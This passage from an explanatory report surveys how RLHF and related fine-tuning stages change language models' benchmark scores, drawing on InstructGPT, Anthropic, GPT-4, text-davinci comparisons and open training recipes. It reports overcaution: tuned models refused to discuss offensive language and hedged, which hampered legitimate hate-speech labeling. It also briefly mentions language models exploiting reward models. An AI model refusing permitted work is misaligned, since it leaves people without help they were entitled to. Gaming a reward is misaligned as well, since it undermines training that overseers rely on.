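With four solved passages in the prompt, the SFT model did as well on DROP as GPT-3, so SFT can't have destroyed the ability to find the answer. It more likely changed how the model phrased answers. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". If a model replies, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44," it is correct, but only 3 of its 12 words match the reference. Precision is 0.25, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.4 if every word counts. Solved examples show the model that it can give the answer alone, without a full sentence.

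The PPO model's lower scores are harder to explain this way. Even with worked examples, it scored about 14 points below the SFT model on SQuADv2, 13 on QuAC and 8 on DROP. RLHF may have made the model worse at reading comprehension, or it may have trained it to give fuller answers even when a few examples show otherwise. OpenAI released the models' answers, so a researcher could check which by grading them for correctness regardless of length.

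The PPO models did not start from the SFT baseline in the table, which makes the effect of reinforcement learning somewhat uncertain. If their starting model had kept more of GPT-3's skill at these tasks than the baseline did, reinforcement learning lowered scores by more than the difference between the SFT and PPO columns suggests. The reward model began as a version of GPT-3 tuned on several public datasets, including DROP and QuAC, but the PPO models still did worse on both.

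### The alignment tax and PPO-ptx

Performance that a model loses on some tasks because of training to make it behave as intended is known as an **alignment tax**. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high tax would encourage developers to use models that are more capable but follow people's intentions less well. Their remedy was PPO-ptx, which adds a third term to the quantity that PPO maximizes:

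$$\gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\big]$$

Here x is a passage from GPT-3's original training data, and the term grows as the model predicts the passage better. The coefficient γ, which the researchers set to 27.8, controls the term's weight relative to the reward. For every response the model wrote during reinforcement learning, it also trained on eight of these passages, which doubled the training time.

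PPO-ptx recovered much of what plain PPO had lost compared with GPT-3. In the zero-shot tests, it regained 16 of the 21 points lost on SQuADv2, 7 of 8 on QuAC and 10 of 15 on translation, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It regained only 2 of 14 points on DROP, as one would expect if SFT caused most of that loss. Labelers rated PPO and PPO-ptx about equally, even though PPO-ptx scored 16 points higher on SQuADv2. The gain in human preference therefore didn't require the full loss in reading comprehension, and the ratings barely reflected that loss.

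The researchers also tried a simpler remedy on the 1.3B model, a stronger KL penalty. They removed the pretraining text, measured the penalty against GPT-3, and raised its coefficient β from 0.02 to as high as 2. For a response 20 times as likely as it was under GPT-3, that would raise the penalty from 0.06 to 6 points of reward. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the model's reward fell sharply. Mixing in pretraining text, with a coefficient of 20 or more on the pretraining term, was enough to recover the scores at the same model size.

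The likely reason is that the two methods act on different text. The KL penalty applies only to the model's responses to customers' prompts. These prompts are mostly English requests for stories, ideas and advice, so the penalty does little to directly constrain how the model translates French or copies a date out of a passage. It also works against the reward on the responses that training is meant to change. The pretraining passages cover many more kinds of writing and leave the model freer to change how it answers customers. Ouyang and colleagues likewise conclude that the pretraining data is critical.

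PPO-ptx didn't remove the problem entirely. Over a training run twice as long, the 1.3B PPO-ptx model went from scoring above GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 to slightly below it.

### Model size in Anthropic's results

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a more favorable result. Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters and tested them on seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (science questions) and TriviaQA (trivia). RLHF lowered the small models' scores, which the paper calls a severe alignment tax. The 13B and 52B RLHF models scored higher than the corresponding base models when the prompts had no worked examples, and about the same when they did.

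Anthropic's models had no SFT stage with written demonstrations. Before RLHF, the researchers put a prompt designed to elicit helpful, honest and harmless behavior in front of various texts, recorded what a base model predicted, and trained the models to make the same predictions without the prompt. This comes close to the comparison most studies lack, between a base model and one trained with RLHF but no SFT. The results suggest that RLHF doesn't have to lower benchmark scores, at least in a large model. They don't prove that RLHF produced the gains, because they also include the effect of training the models to imitate the prompted base model.

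Model size had nearly the opposite effect in OpenAI's results from the one in Anthropic's. In the zero-shot test on SQuADv2, OpenAI's 1.3B PPO model scored 8.5 points above the SFT model of the same size, the 6B model was about level, and the 175B model scored 14 points below. On translation, the three PPO models lost 5.7, 8.0 and 12.7 points, in order of increasing size. Anthropic used no pretraining text during reinforcement learning and a KL coefficient of 0.001, far below OpenAI's 0.02, so the safeguards that OpenAI relied on can't explain why Anthropic's large models did better.

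The choice of benchmarks may explain some of the difference. Most of Anthropic's tests are multiple-choice, whereas OpenAI's worst losses came on tasks where the model writes the answer. TriviaQA, the one benchmark that didn't improve for Anthropic's large models, also requires a written answer. But the two companies' results also differ on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test on which OpenAI's 175B model lost a little after plain PPO. The reward models may matter too. OpenAI used a 6B reward model for language models of every size, while Bai and colleagues trained reward models of up to 52B and found that larger ones were harder for a language model to exploit.

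Bai and colleagues also tested whether RLHF on ordinary conversation would improve programming. They took models already tuned on Python code and gave them RLHF with almost no code in the preference data. The larger models then solved more problems on HumanEval, where the model must complete a short function. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the models had become better at following instructions in general. But the gains were modest, and prompting the original models with a couple of code examples worked slightly better, so RLHF mainly removed the need for that prompt.

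### Exam scores

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) compares SFT with RLHF on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 Chinese multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. The model's score fell after PPO, but it fell less when the model also trained on pretraining text during PPO (PPO-ptx). This is cleaner evidence than a comparison with a base model, because starting from the SFT model isolates the effect of PPO. The size of PPO-ptx's benefit is less clear, because Zheng and colleagues describe their standard version of PPO as already including some pretraining text.

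Their human raters nevertheless preferred the RLHF models to the SFT models in both Chinese and English. For the English model, the preference was much stronger on harmful requests (62% to 5%, with the rest ties) than on ordinary requests for help (44% to 30%). As with InstructGPT, people liked the model more even though its score on fixed-answer questions fell.

OpenAI found almost no change in a similar comparison for GPT-4. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams, and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that training after the base stage "does not substantially alter base model capability". Scores on individual exams moved in both directions:

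| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP art history | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Some of these changes amount to only a few questions. For example, the GRE scores seem to come from a 40-question section, so the 10-point gain would be four questions. The steady average could therefore combine real gains and losses with a lot of noise. OpenAI doesn't report a score after SFT alone, so the comparison covers all the training between the base model and the final one.

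OpenAI left out the exams' free-response questions because its method of collecting written answers probably favored a model that could follow instructions. That was sensible for a study of what the two models know. But it removed the questions on which a base model's failure to follow instructions would matter most, so the 0.3-point difference is weak evidence about instruction following.

### Losses from supervised fine-tuning

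More recent work shows that an alignment tax can occur without any reinforcement learning. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used ordinary SFT to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, on the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rather than people judged the responses. This training lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability such as MMLU.

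The remedy uses a technique from PPO to make the model learn from example answers in smaller steps. Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of each token in the example answer. The modified version stops once that probability passes a set multiple of the token's probability under a recent copy of the model, 1.28 times in the main experiments. If the recent copy gave a token a probability of 10%, training stops raising it at 12.8% until the copy is updated.

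In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained two models that already followed instructions on long solutions to mathematics problems. They then tested them on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose constraints a program can check:

| Model | Before | Ordinary SFT | SFT with KL penalty | Modified SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.9 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 78.1 | 33.5 | 34.2 | 69.8 |

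Here instruction following itself declined. Part of the decline may come from the test's limit of 4,096 tokens per response, which a model trained to reason at length could reach before finishing its answer. A KL penalty again gave almost no protection, although the researchers report only one strength for it. Later reinforcement learning on mathematics problems didn't reverse the decline. Afterwards, the Qwen model that had gone through ordinary SFT scored 53.9 and the Llama model 31.9. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't restore instruction following when the reward is unrelated to it.

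Preference tuning's apparent share of the total improvement can also depend heavily on the type of SFT that precedes it. Zhu and colleagues applied DPO to Qwen3-4B-Base after each kind of SFT and measured win rates on Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges responses to difficult user requests. After ordinary SFT, DPO raised the win rate from 17.9% to 26.5%. After the modified version, it raised the rate from 11.4% to 36.4%, nearly three times the gain.

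### Reinforcement learning for text classifiers

InstructGPT's reward model learned mostly from open-ended requests, so its results can't show how much the same methods could help with classification if designed for it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ClaHF* with classifiers built on fairly small language models such as BERT and RoBERTa. These classifiers give a probability for each label and don't write text or take instructions.

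The researchers first ran SFT on labeled examples, then turned the same labels into preference data. On a dataset with five levels of sentiment, for example, a review labeled "positive" gives the ranking positive, very positive, neutral, negative, very negative. They trained a reward model to score the correct label highest and the wrong ones in the order of the ranking. They then used PPO to train the classifier on these scores, with the usual KL penalty.

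On every dataset, the average score across the different language models went up:

| Dataset | Task | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | Five levels of sentiment | 1.54 points |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 0.92 |
| Devign | Whether code has a security flaw | 0.85 |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative sentiment | 0.68 |
| Emotion | Six emotions in Twitter messages | 0.61 |
| BigCloneBench | Whether two pieces of code do the same thing | 0.40 |
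| AG News | Four news topics | 0.25 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.24 |

The figures are percentage points of accuracy, except for CoLA, where they are the correlation between predicted and true labels, multiplied by 100. The classifiers' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. With Qwen3 on the Emotion dataset, the average gap between the two fell from 6.75 to 5.06 points. The gains are small but consistent, so reinforcement learning can improve classification when the reward is based on the correct label.

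The method used the datasets' existing human labels and no new human feedback. Nobody compared two outputs and chose the better one, so Xu and colleagues call it "human feedback-inspired". Five of the eight datasets have only two labels, so ranking the correct label above the wrong one adds no information beyond what SFT had already used. The improvement on those datasets must come from the extra training or the way it used the labels. Ranking the wrong answers adds some information only in the other three datasets, which have more than two labels.

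An experiment with Qwen3 on the Emotion dataset suggests that ranking the wrong labels helps. Accuracy was 92.57% after SFT, 93.15% when the reward model learned only to put the correct label first, and 93.62% when it also learned the order of the wrong ones. However, the only baseline was standard SFT. Without a test of simpler supervised methods that also treat some wrong labels as better than others, the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary for the gain.

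## Comparisons of released models across many tasks

OpenAI's own benchmark results cover too few datasets to show which kinds of task RLHF helps with. Researchers outside the company have tested its released models on dozens more. They couldn't retrain the models with one stage left out, so they compared the released versions with each other. The most useful comparison is between two models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Of these two, OpenAI used reinforcement learning only for text-davinci-003. That model does slightly better on most classification tasks, but some of its largest gains disappear when the prompt includes worked examples. On writing tasks, the size of its measured advantage depends on how people judge the text.

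### How text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 differ

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces both models to code-davinci-002, a base model that OpenAI trained on text and code. OpenAI then trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, a supervised method that uses answers written by people and model answers that labelers rated 7 out of 7.

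Labelers chose some of the answers that text-davinci-002 imitated, so it had already learned from human feedback. Comparing the two models therefore comes closer to measuring what a reward model and PPO add to imitating highly rated answers. It can't measure what human feedback adds to written demonstrations, and RLHF's advantage over demonstrations alone could be larger than the difference between these models.

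Even that assumes that nothing else changed between the two models. OpenAI didn't publish the training data for either, and it warned that models trained by the same method might have used different data. Text-davinci-003 came out months later and may have been trained on better demonstrations as well as with PPO. OpenAI withdrew both models in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can run new tests on them.

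### Social-science classification

Ziems and colleagues tested the claim about RLHF most directly. They gave the models 20 social science classification tasks without worked examples in the prompt. For each task, the researcher who knew it best wrote a prompt, and gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, paraphrased the prompt four times. Each score is the macro F1 averaged over the five prompts, on a test set of at most 500 examples.

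They report that the models with RLHF scored 3.5 points higher on average than text-davinci-002. Their table of results shows slightly larger gains of 3.7 points for text-davinci-003 and 4.1 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The scores for text-davinci-003 appear below in order of improvement, beside those of FLAN-UL2, an open 20-billion-parameter model without preference tuning.

| Task | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Change | FLAN-UL2 |
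|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did an argument change someone's mind? | 33.3 | 53.9 | +20.6 | 43.1 |
| Is a Wikipedia editor an administrator? | 39.2 | 51.9 | +12.7 | 56.9 |
| Type of figurative language | 45.6 | 57.8 | +12.2 | 62.3 |
| Movie character's trope | 16.3 | 26.6 | +10.3 | 28.6 |
| Emotion in a tweet | 36.8 | 44.0 | +7.2 | 70.8 |
| Politeness of a request | 33.1 | 39.4 | +6.3 | 53.4 |
| Will a conversation turn toxic? | 41.8 | 46.9 | +5.1 | 48.2 |
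| New events in a story | 48.8 | 52.4 | +3.6 | 50.6 |
| Misinformation in a headline | 70.2 | 73.7 | +3.5 | 77.4 |
| Is a text a joke? | 29.7 | 33.0 | +3.3 | 56.8 |
| Role of a comment in a discussion | 35.1 | 36.4 | +1.3 | 39.6 |
| Participants and places in an event | 21.6 | 22.9 | +1.3 | none |
| Ideology of a sentence | 46.0 | 46.8 | +0.8 | 46.4 |
| Type of implicit hate speech | 18.4 | 19.2 | +0.8 | 32.0 |
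| Ideology of an article | 42.8 | 43.4 | +0.6 | 38.8 |
| Empathy in a reply | 16.9 | 17.4 | +0.5 | 34.7 |
| Features of Indian English | 17.1 | 14.7 | −2.4 | 32.9 |
| Persuasion strategy in a request | 21.6 | 17.5 | −4.1 | 43.5 |
| Is a word used in the same sense? | 41.9 | 37.4 | −4.5 | 41.6 |
| Stance toward Donald Trump | 46.4 | 41.3 | −5.1 | 48.1 |

Text-davinci-003 scored higher on 16 of the 20 tasks. If each task were a coin toss, the chance of it winning at least 16 would be below 1%, so it is very likely the better model for this kind of work. But the median gain is only 2.3 points, and the four largest gains make up three quarters of the net total. Without those four tasks, the average gain is 1.1 points.

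Much of the largest gain comes from the scoring method. In that task, the model reads a Reddit exchange and predicts whether an argument changed the other person's mind, and exactly half of the test arguments did. A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for the "yes" class, which gives an F1 of 0.667. Its F1 for the "no" class is 0, so its macro F1 is 0.333. Text-davinci-002 scored exactly 33.3, which suggests that it gave the same answer every time.

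Text-davinci-003 gave both answers and had an F1 score of 53.9, compared with 50 for random guessing. Ziems and colleagues also report its chance-corrected agreement with the correct labels as 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement. With evenly split classes, that means about 57% of its answers were right. A constant answer is right 50% of the time, so the gain of 20.6 points in F1 corresponds to only about 7 points of accuracy.

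The second-largest gain, on identifying administrators, also took the model from below the score for guessing (49.5) to just above it. On empathy, both models stayed close to 16.7, the score for always giving the same answer when there are three equal classes. A model that uses every label may well be responding to the prompt better than one that repeats a single label, but this is weak evidence that it can recognize a persuasive argument.

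The method may have hidden a benefit of RLHF. The researchers used next-token probabilities, which both text-davinci models provide, to restrict the models' answers to the valid labels, so neither model could lose points by chatting, refusing or answering in the wrong form. The scores therefore measure how well the models chose among the labels, and would not reflect any improvement in keeping to the labels without being forced.

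Other changes between OpenAI's models made a bigger difference. The average score rose by 11 points from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, both trained with FeedME, and by 3.7 points from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. For text-davinci-002, OpenAI replaced GPT-3 with a base model trained on code as well as text, and Ziems and colleagues say it also used more instruction data. If undisclosed changes can add 11 points without reinforcement learning, they could easily account for some or all of the later 3.7-point gain.

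The models with RLHF also differed in which tasks they improved on. On misinformation, text-davinci-003 scored 3.5 points higher than text-davinci-002, while gpt-3.5-turbo scored 15.2 points lower. Both beat text-davinci-002 on only 12 of the 20 tasks. GPT-4, which also had RLHF, averaged 37.0, slightly below text-davinci-003's 38.8. It scored 26.9 on misinformation, less than a model would score by always giving the same answer. The GPT-4 figures may be unreliable, because two of the paper's tables list the same score of 59.7 for different tasks.

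Ziems and colleagues suggest one way tuning for general use could hurt classification. In their early tests, the models hedged when uncertain, refused to discuss offensive language and went beyond the labels in the prompt. These behaviors might be reasonable in a cautious assistant, but they get in the way of tasks like labeling hate speech. The researchers wrote their prompts to discourage them, so the published scores probably understate the problem for people who use simpler prompts.

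### Better classification without preference tuning

FLAN-UL2 beat text-davinci-003 on 15 of the 19 tasks for which both have scores. It averaged 47.7 on those 19 tasks, compared with 39.7 for text-davinci-003 and 35.8 for text-davinci-002. Its lead over text-davinci-003 was about twice text-davinci-003's lead over text-davinci-002. FLAN-UL2 is probably also much smaller than text-davinci-003, though OpenAI never confirmed the latter's size.

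The comparison may favor FLAN because some of the public datasets it was trained on resemble the tests or may even share examples with them. The emotion scores look suspicious because FLAN-T5 Base, with only about 250 million parameters, scored 63.8, while text-davinci-003 scored 44.0. But the emotion task alone can't explain FLAN-UL2's lead, since FLAN-UL2 still averages 7 points more than text-davinci-003 without it.

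More general practice could explain the rest, since the model repeatedly chooses labels from lists during FLAN training. Either kind of overlap makes it harder to conclude that supervised training on FLAN is a better method than RLHF. Still, the scores show that a model can follow classification instructions well without preference tuning. Ziems and colleagues accordingly recommend open models such as FLAN for classification, and for writing they recommend large models trained on human preferences.

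### Scores with and without worked examples

Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on nine language-understanding tasks, using 21 datasets. They conclude that OpenAI used RLHF to make a model's responses more human-like, "rather than directly improving its performance". They report that text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks, but worse at judging sentiment and deciding whether two texts mean the same thing.

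Their summary of the scores without worked examples is more favorable to RLHF than this. Text-davinci-003 scored higher on 13 of the 20 datasets for which both models have scores, with a median gain of 3 points and a mean of 7. It scored higher on film-review sentiment (91.8 against 90.6) and on one of the two tests of whether texts mean the same thing (81.2 against 69.5), but 0.7 points lower on the other. Nearly all of the net gain came from six datasets, three on whether one sentence follows from another and three on labeling parts of speech. The average gain across the other 14 was less than a point.

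The results for each task also cover prompts with three worked examples. The table below shows one dataset per task, with scores averaged over three prompts. The base model is code-davinci-002.

| Task and dataset | Base, no examples | 002, no examples | 003, no examples | Base, three examples | 002, three examples | 003, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a laptop's features (SemEval) | 92.9 | 86.4 | 83.8 | 97.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
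| Sentiment of a film review (IMDB) | 88.7 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 84.7 | 87.3 | 85.7 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 56.7 | 47.4 | 67.2 | 74.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 37.7 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 80.3 | 83.0 |
| What does a pronoun refer to? (WSC) | 50.7 | 61.5 | 62.1 | 57.0 | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Answer a question from a passage (SQuAD 1.1) | 83.6 | 78.6 | 66.8 | 86.6 | 82.7 | 89.6 |
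| Label parts of speech (WSJ) | 46.5 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 85.7 | 79.5 | 83.7 |
| Find names in a text (CoNLL 2003) | 69.0 | 54.7 | 50.5 | 54.5 | 61.6 | 57.7 |
| Identify how two entities are related (Tacred) | 12.8 | 12.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 22.0 |

Without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 led text-davinci-002 by 20 points on SNLI and 18 on QQP. With three examples, the models tied on SNLI and text-davinci-003 led by less than 3 points on QQP. OpenAI's InstructGPT results on entailment followed the same pattern, and in both cases the reason may be that RLHF mainly helped the model work out what it was being asked to do.

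On SQuAD the examples had the opposite effect, moving text-davinci-003 from 12 points behind text-davinci-002 to 7 points ahead. Without examples to copy, text-davinci-003 probably lost points for answering in full sentences, which is how Ye and colleagues explain gpt-3.5-turbo's low scores on the same test. The change suggests that RLHF does not necessarily harm reading comprehension, though it may have done so in the version of InstructGPT trained with plain PPO.

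Even with examples, text-davinci-003 still led by 25 points on a Chinese part-of-speech dataset and by 12 on one of the other inference datasets. The base model, which had no instruction tuning, also did well once it had examples. It beat both tuned models on laptop reviews, SNLI and WSJ, and came within a few points of text-davinci-003 on several other datasets.

Small differences in these tables mean little, because Ye and colleagues used samples of different sizes. They tested the base model on 100 examples per dataset, text-davinci-002 on up to 1,000, and text-davinci-003 on every example. With 100 examples, the margin of error can approach 10 points. The tables also conflict in places. On WSJ, text-davinci-003 leads by 18 points in the summary but by 4 in the average over prompts.

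The same researchers tested how well the original GPT-3 understood instructions by counting how often its reply was usable as an answer, with and without the word "Answer" at the end of the prompt. Adding the word raised the share of usable replies from 0% to 86% on SNLI and from 0% to 100% on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Yet the model's accuracy on MRPC was only 32%, and with three examples it was 68%. These two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model had switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. A single word can therefore be enough to get a base model to reply in the right form, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model can perform the task.

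RLHF doesn't guarantee replies in the right format, either. On two English part-of-speech datasets, gpt-3.5-turbo failed to produce the expected format with either no examples or one, while text-davinci-002 succeeded each time. Ye and colleagues suggest that gpt-3.5-turbo may be a smaller model and that tuning for chat weakened it on tasks that don't involve conversation.

Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports a similar effect of examples. Scale, which supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003, asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. Without examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002's, and about equal to text-davinci-002's with four examples. With four examples each, text-davinci-003 was slightly less accurate, at 87.2% against 91.6%, a difference of 11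 reviews.

### Altered text and missing labels

A model that understands a task should stay accurate when the wording changes in ways that don't matter. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, tested text-davinci-003 on the same 21 datasets after altering them in 66 ways. The team overlaps heavily with Ye's, and the two papers share many scores, so they amount to one body of evidence.

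In one altered version of SQuAD, the researchers added a misleading sentence to the passages. With three worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003's score fell by 22 points, text-davinci-002's by 21 and text-davinci-001's by 20. RLHF did not make text-davinci-003 harder to mislead, although that model scored higher on the original passages.

Ye and colleagues' results for inference are more damaging. Text-davinci-003 scored between 64% and 67% on the original versions of the three datasets, against 47% to 53% for text-davinci-002. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence, both models fell to between 34% and 37%, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels, and text-davinci-003 lost its whole advantage. It kept its advantage when the researchers instead replaced words with their antonyms. Gpt-3.5-turbo still scored between 49% and 60% with the irrelevant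 sentence added, so other models with RLHF need not share the weakness.

Chen and colleagues also found that text-davinci-003 often called film reviews "neutral" when the only valid labels were positive and negative. They suspect that the model had learned a different set of labels during instruction tuning, which would make SFT the cause. A preference for mild answers is another possible explanation. In an error analysis by Ziems and colleagues, ChatGPT recognized only 9% of impolite requests, compared with 41% for text-davinci-002, and labeled many more of them neutral. Still, text-davinci-003 scored about the same as text-davinci-002 on film reviews overall, and gpt-3.5-turbo had a higher average score than text-davinci-002 on politeness.

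### Explanations and rewritten text

Ziems and colleagues also tested models on five writing tasks. The models summarized what had made a Reddit user feel a given emotion, stated what a misleading headline implied, explained figures of speech, spelled out the prejudice behind offensive remarks, and rewrote negative thoughts more positively. The researchers left out the FLAN models because these had failed to follow the instructions, although their training had worked well for choosing labels. But text-davinci-002, which was trained without reinforcement learning, could do the writing tasks, so reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for them.

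For each task, one specialist rated the outputs from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The faithfulness ratings come closest to measuring instruction following, because a faithful text had to fit both the source and the task definition. Separately, two of the researchers ranked outputs against human-written answers from the dataset, also without knowing the origin of each text. They counted a model as better than the human only when both agreed.

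| Task | Faithfulness: 002 | Faithfulness: 003 | Faithfulness: GPT-3.5 | Ranked above human: 002 | Ranked above human: 003 | Ranked above human: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion summary | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 37.5% | 59.1% | 68.2% |
| Implied misinformation | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 21.4% | 38.9% | 27.8% |
| Figurative language | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 25.0% | 47.0% | 37.9% |
| Implied prejudice | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 29.3% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
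| Positive rewriting | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 10.0% | 48.5% | 56.1% |
| Average | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 24.6% | 48.7% | 51.2% |

Judging by the rankings, RLHF made a large and consistent difference. Text-davinci-003 beat the human answer about twice as often as text-davinci-002 and did better on all five tasks. Ziems and colleagues conclude that the writing tasks they tested, unlike classification, "seem to systematically benefit from human feedback".

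The specialists' ratings hardly support that conclusion. The specialists rated text-davinci-003 more faithful than text-davinci-002 on three tasks and less faithful on two. Averaged over faithfulness, relevance, coherence and fluency, the ratings rose from 3.67 for text-davinci-002 to 3.75 for text-davinci-003. The earlier change from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, which involved no reinforcement learning, had raised the same average from 2.98 to 3.67. GPT-3.5 scored 3.90 and GPT-4 scored 3.83.

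The two methods disagree most clearly on misinformation. The specialist rated text-davinci-002 higher than text-davinci-003 on all four qualities, but the researchers ranked text-davinci-002 above the human answer much less often than they did text-davinci-003. The order wouldn't reverse just because a ranking can pick up small differences that a five-point scale misses. The judges may have wanted different things from an explanation. Chance may also have played a part, because some of the percentages look like they come from very few comparisons (21.4% is 3 out of 14, and 38.9% is 7 out of 18).

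Some of Scale's tests suggest what people may have liked about text-davinci-003. It rhymed throughout when asked for a short rhyming poem about winter in New York, while text-davinci-002 mostly did not. It also came closer to iambic pentameter on request. These examples suggest that text-davinci-003 follows explicit instructions about form better, though Scale doesn't report how often either model succeeded. In a test with 100 outputs, Scale's workers preferred the explanations text-davinci-003 gave for its review labels about 75% of the time, even though text-davinci-002 had an example to follow.

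Text-davinci-003 also wrote more than text-davinci-002. When Scale had both models summarize the opening paragraphs of 60 Wikipedia articles, text-davinci-003's summaries were about 65% longer. When asked for a single sentence, text-davinci-003 averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. Scale thought the extra material usually helped but made the summaries wordy, and it recommended text-davinci-002 to customers who needed brevity.

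### News summaries

Summarization also shows how much a model can improve at writing without reinforcement learning. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had people rate summaries by ten language models. They used 100 articles from each of two collections, and three annotators rated every summary. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the models had to write three sentences:

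| Model and prompt | Faithful to the article (0–1) | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, no examples | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| Instruct Ada 350M, no examples | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci 175B, no examples | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| GPT-3 175B, five examples | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Instruct Davinci 175B, five examples | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning matters more than size, since the smallest Instruct model beat a base model 500 times larger. They use "instruction tuning" for both supervised and reinforcement learning, so the result is not necessarily evidence for RLHF. The Instruct Davinci model appears to be text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained with FeedME. If so, coherence rose from 2.65 to 4.15 without PPO, though part of that improvement may come from a different base model.

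GPT-3's worst problem was that it kept writing after it had finished. In one case, it summarized an article about a £140,000 handbag, wrongly calling the bag the most expensive in the world, and then added a question about the article's main idea. Giving it five examples cut its deficit in coherence from 1.50 to 0.18 and in relevance from 1.10 to 0.15.

On the second collection, which consists of BBC articles, examples narrowed the gap partly by making the tuned model worse. Instruct Davinci's faithfulness score fell from 0.97 to 0.77. The examples came from the dataset's reference summaries, which annotators rated as faithful only 37% of the time, so the model may have copied their faults.

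More recent base models may need less instruction tuning to summarize well. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compares 19 small models and finds that most summarize news about equally well before and after instruction tuning. The untuned versions are often more factually accurate. Llama 3.2 is the exception, because its base models include too many details and tuning makes their summaries more general. One likely reason for the difference from GPT-3 is that developers now train base models on text that includes more instructions and answers. If so, comparing such a base model with its tuned version would understate how much the model learned from examples of instruction following, whether or not the developers used RLHF.

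## Experiments that add one training stage at a time

Outsiders who compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 couldn't tell how much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI may have changed the training data at the same time. Developers with open recipes avoid this problem by saving a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each training stage and publishing its scores. Each stage starts from the previous checkpoint, so the difference in scores between two consecutive checkpoints shows the effect of the stage between them.

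Preference tuning raised chat scores in every recent recipe that reports them. It also usually raised scores for following explicit constraints by several points when applied straight after SFT. But after reinforcement learning on constraints that a program can check, it raised those scores only slightly or lowered them by a few points.

Most of these series begin with the SFT model because developers rarely run the same tests on the base model. They show what preference tuning adds to SFT, but not what SFT added to the base model. The developers also collected few new preferences from people. An AI judge or an existing reward model usually evaluated the responses, so the results are better evidence about preference tuning in general than about human feedback.

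### Changes at each stage

The fullest record comes from Apertus 1.5, two models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from a group of Swiss research institutions. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives scores on 37 benchmarks after SFT, after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and after DPO. The 8B model then had a short final stage, charter alignment, in which another model criticized its responses using a published set of principles.

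*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages that Amazon applied to the open base model GLM-4.5-Air-Base, ending with RLHF. *Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, 2025) reports on three NVIDIA models, and its figures for RLHF are clearest for the 49B Super.

The table gives the change in points over each stage. A dash means that the developers gave no before-and-after score for that stage.

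| Model and stage | Source of the verdicts | Knowledge | Reasoning and mathematics | Constraint-following | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, verifiable rewards | Programs | MMLU-Pro +2.9 | MATH +4.5 | IFEval +5.6 | AlpacaEval +0.6 |
| Apertus 8B, DPO | AI judge | MMLU-Pro +6.4 | MATH +4.9 | IFEval +3.8 | AlpacaEval +12.1 |
| Apertus 8B, charter alignment | AI critic | MMLU-Pro −0.2 | MATH −3.2 | IFEval +0.4 | AlpacaEval +10.0 |
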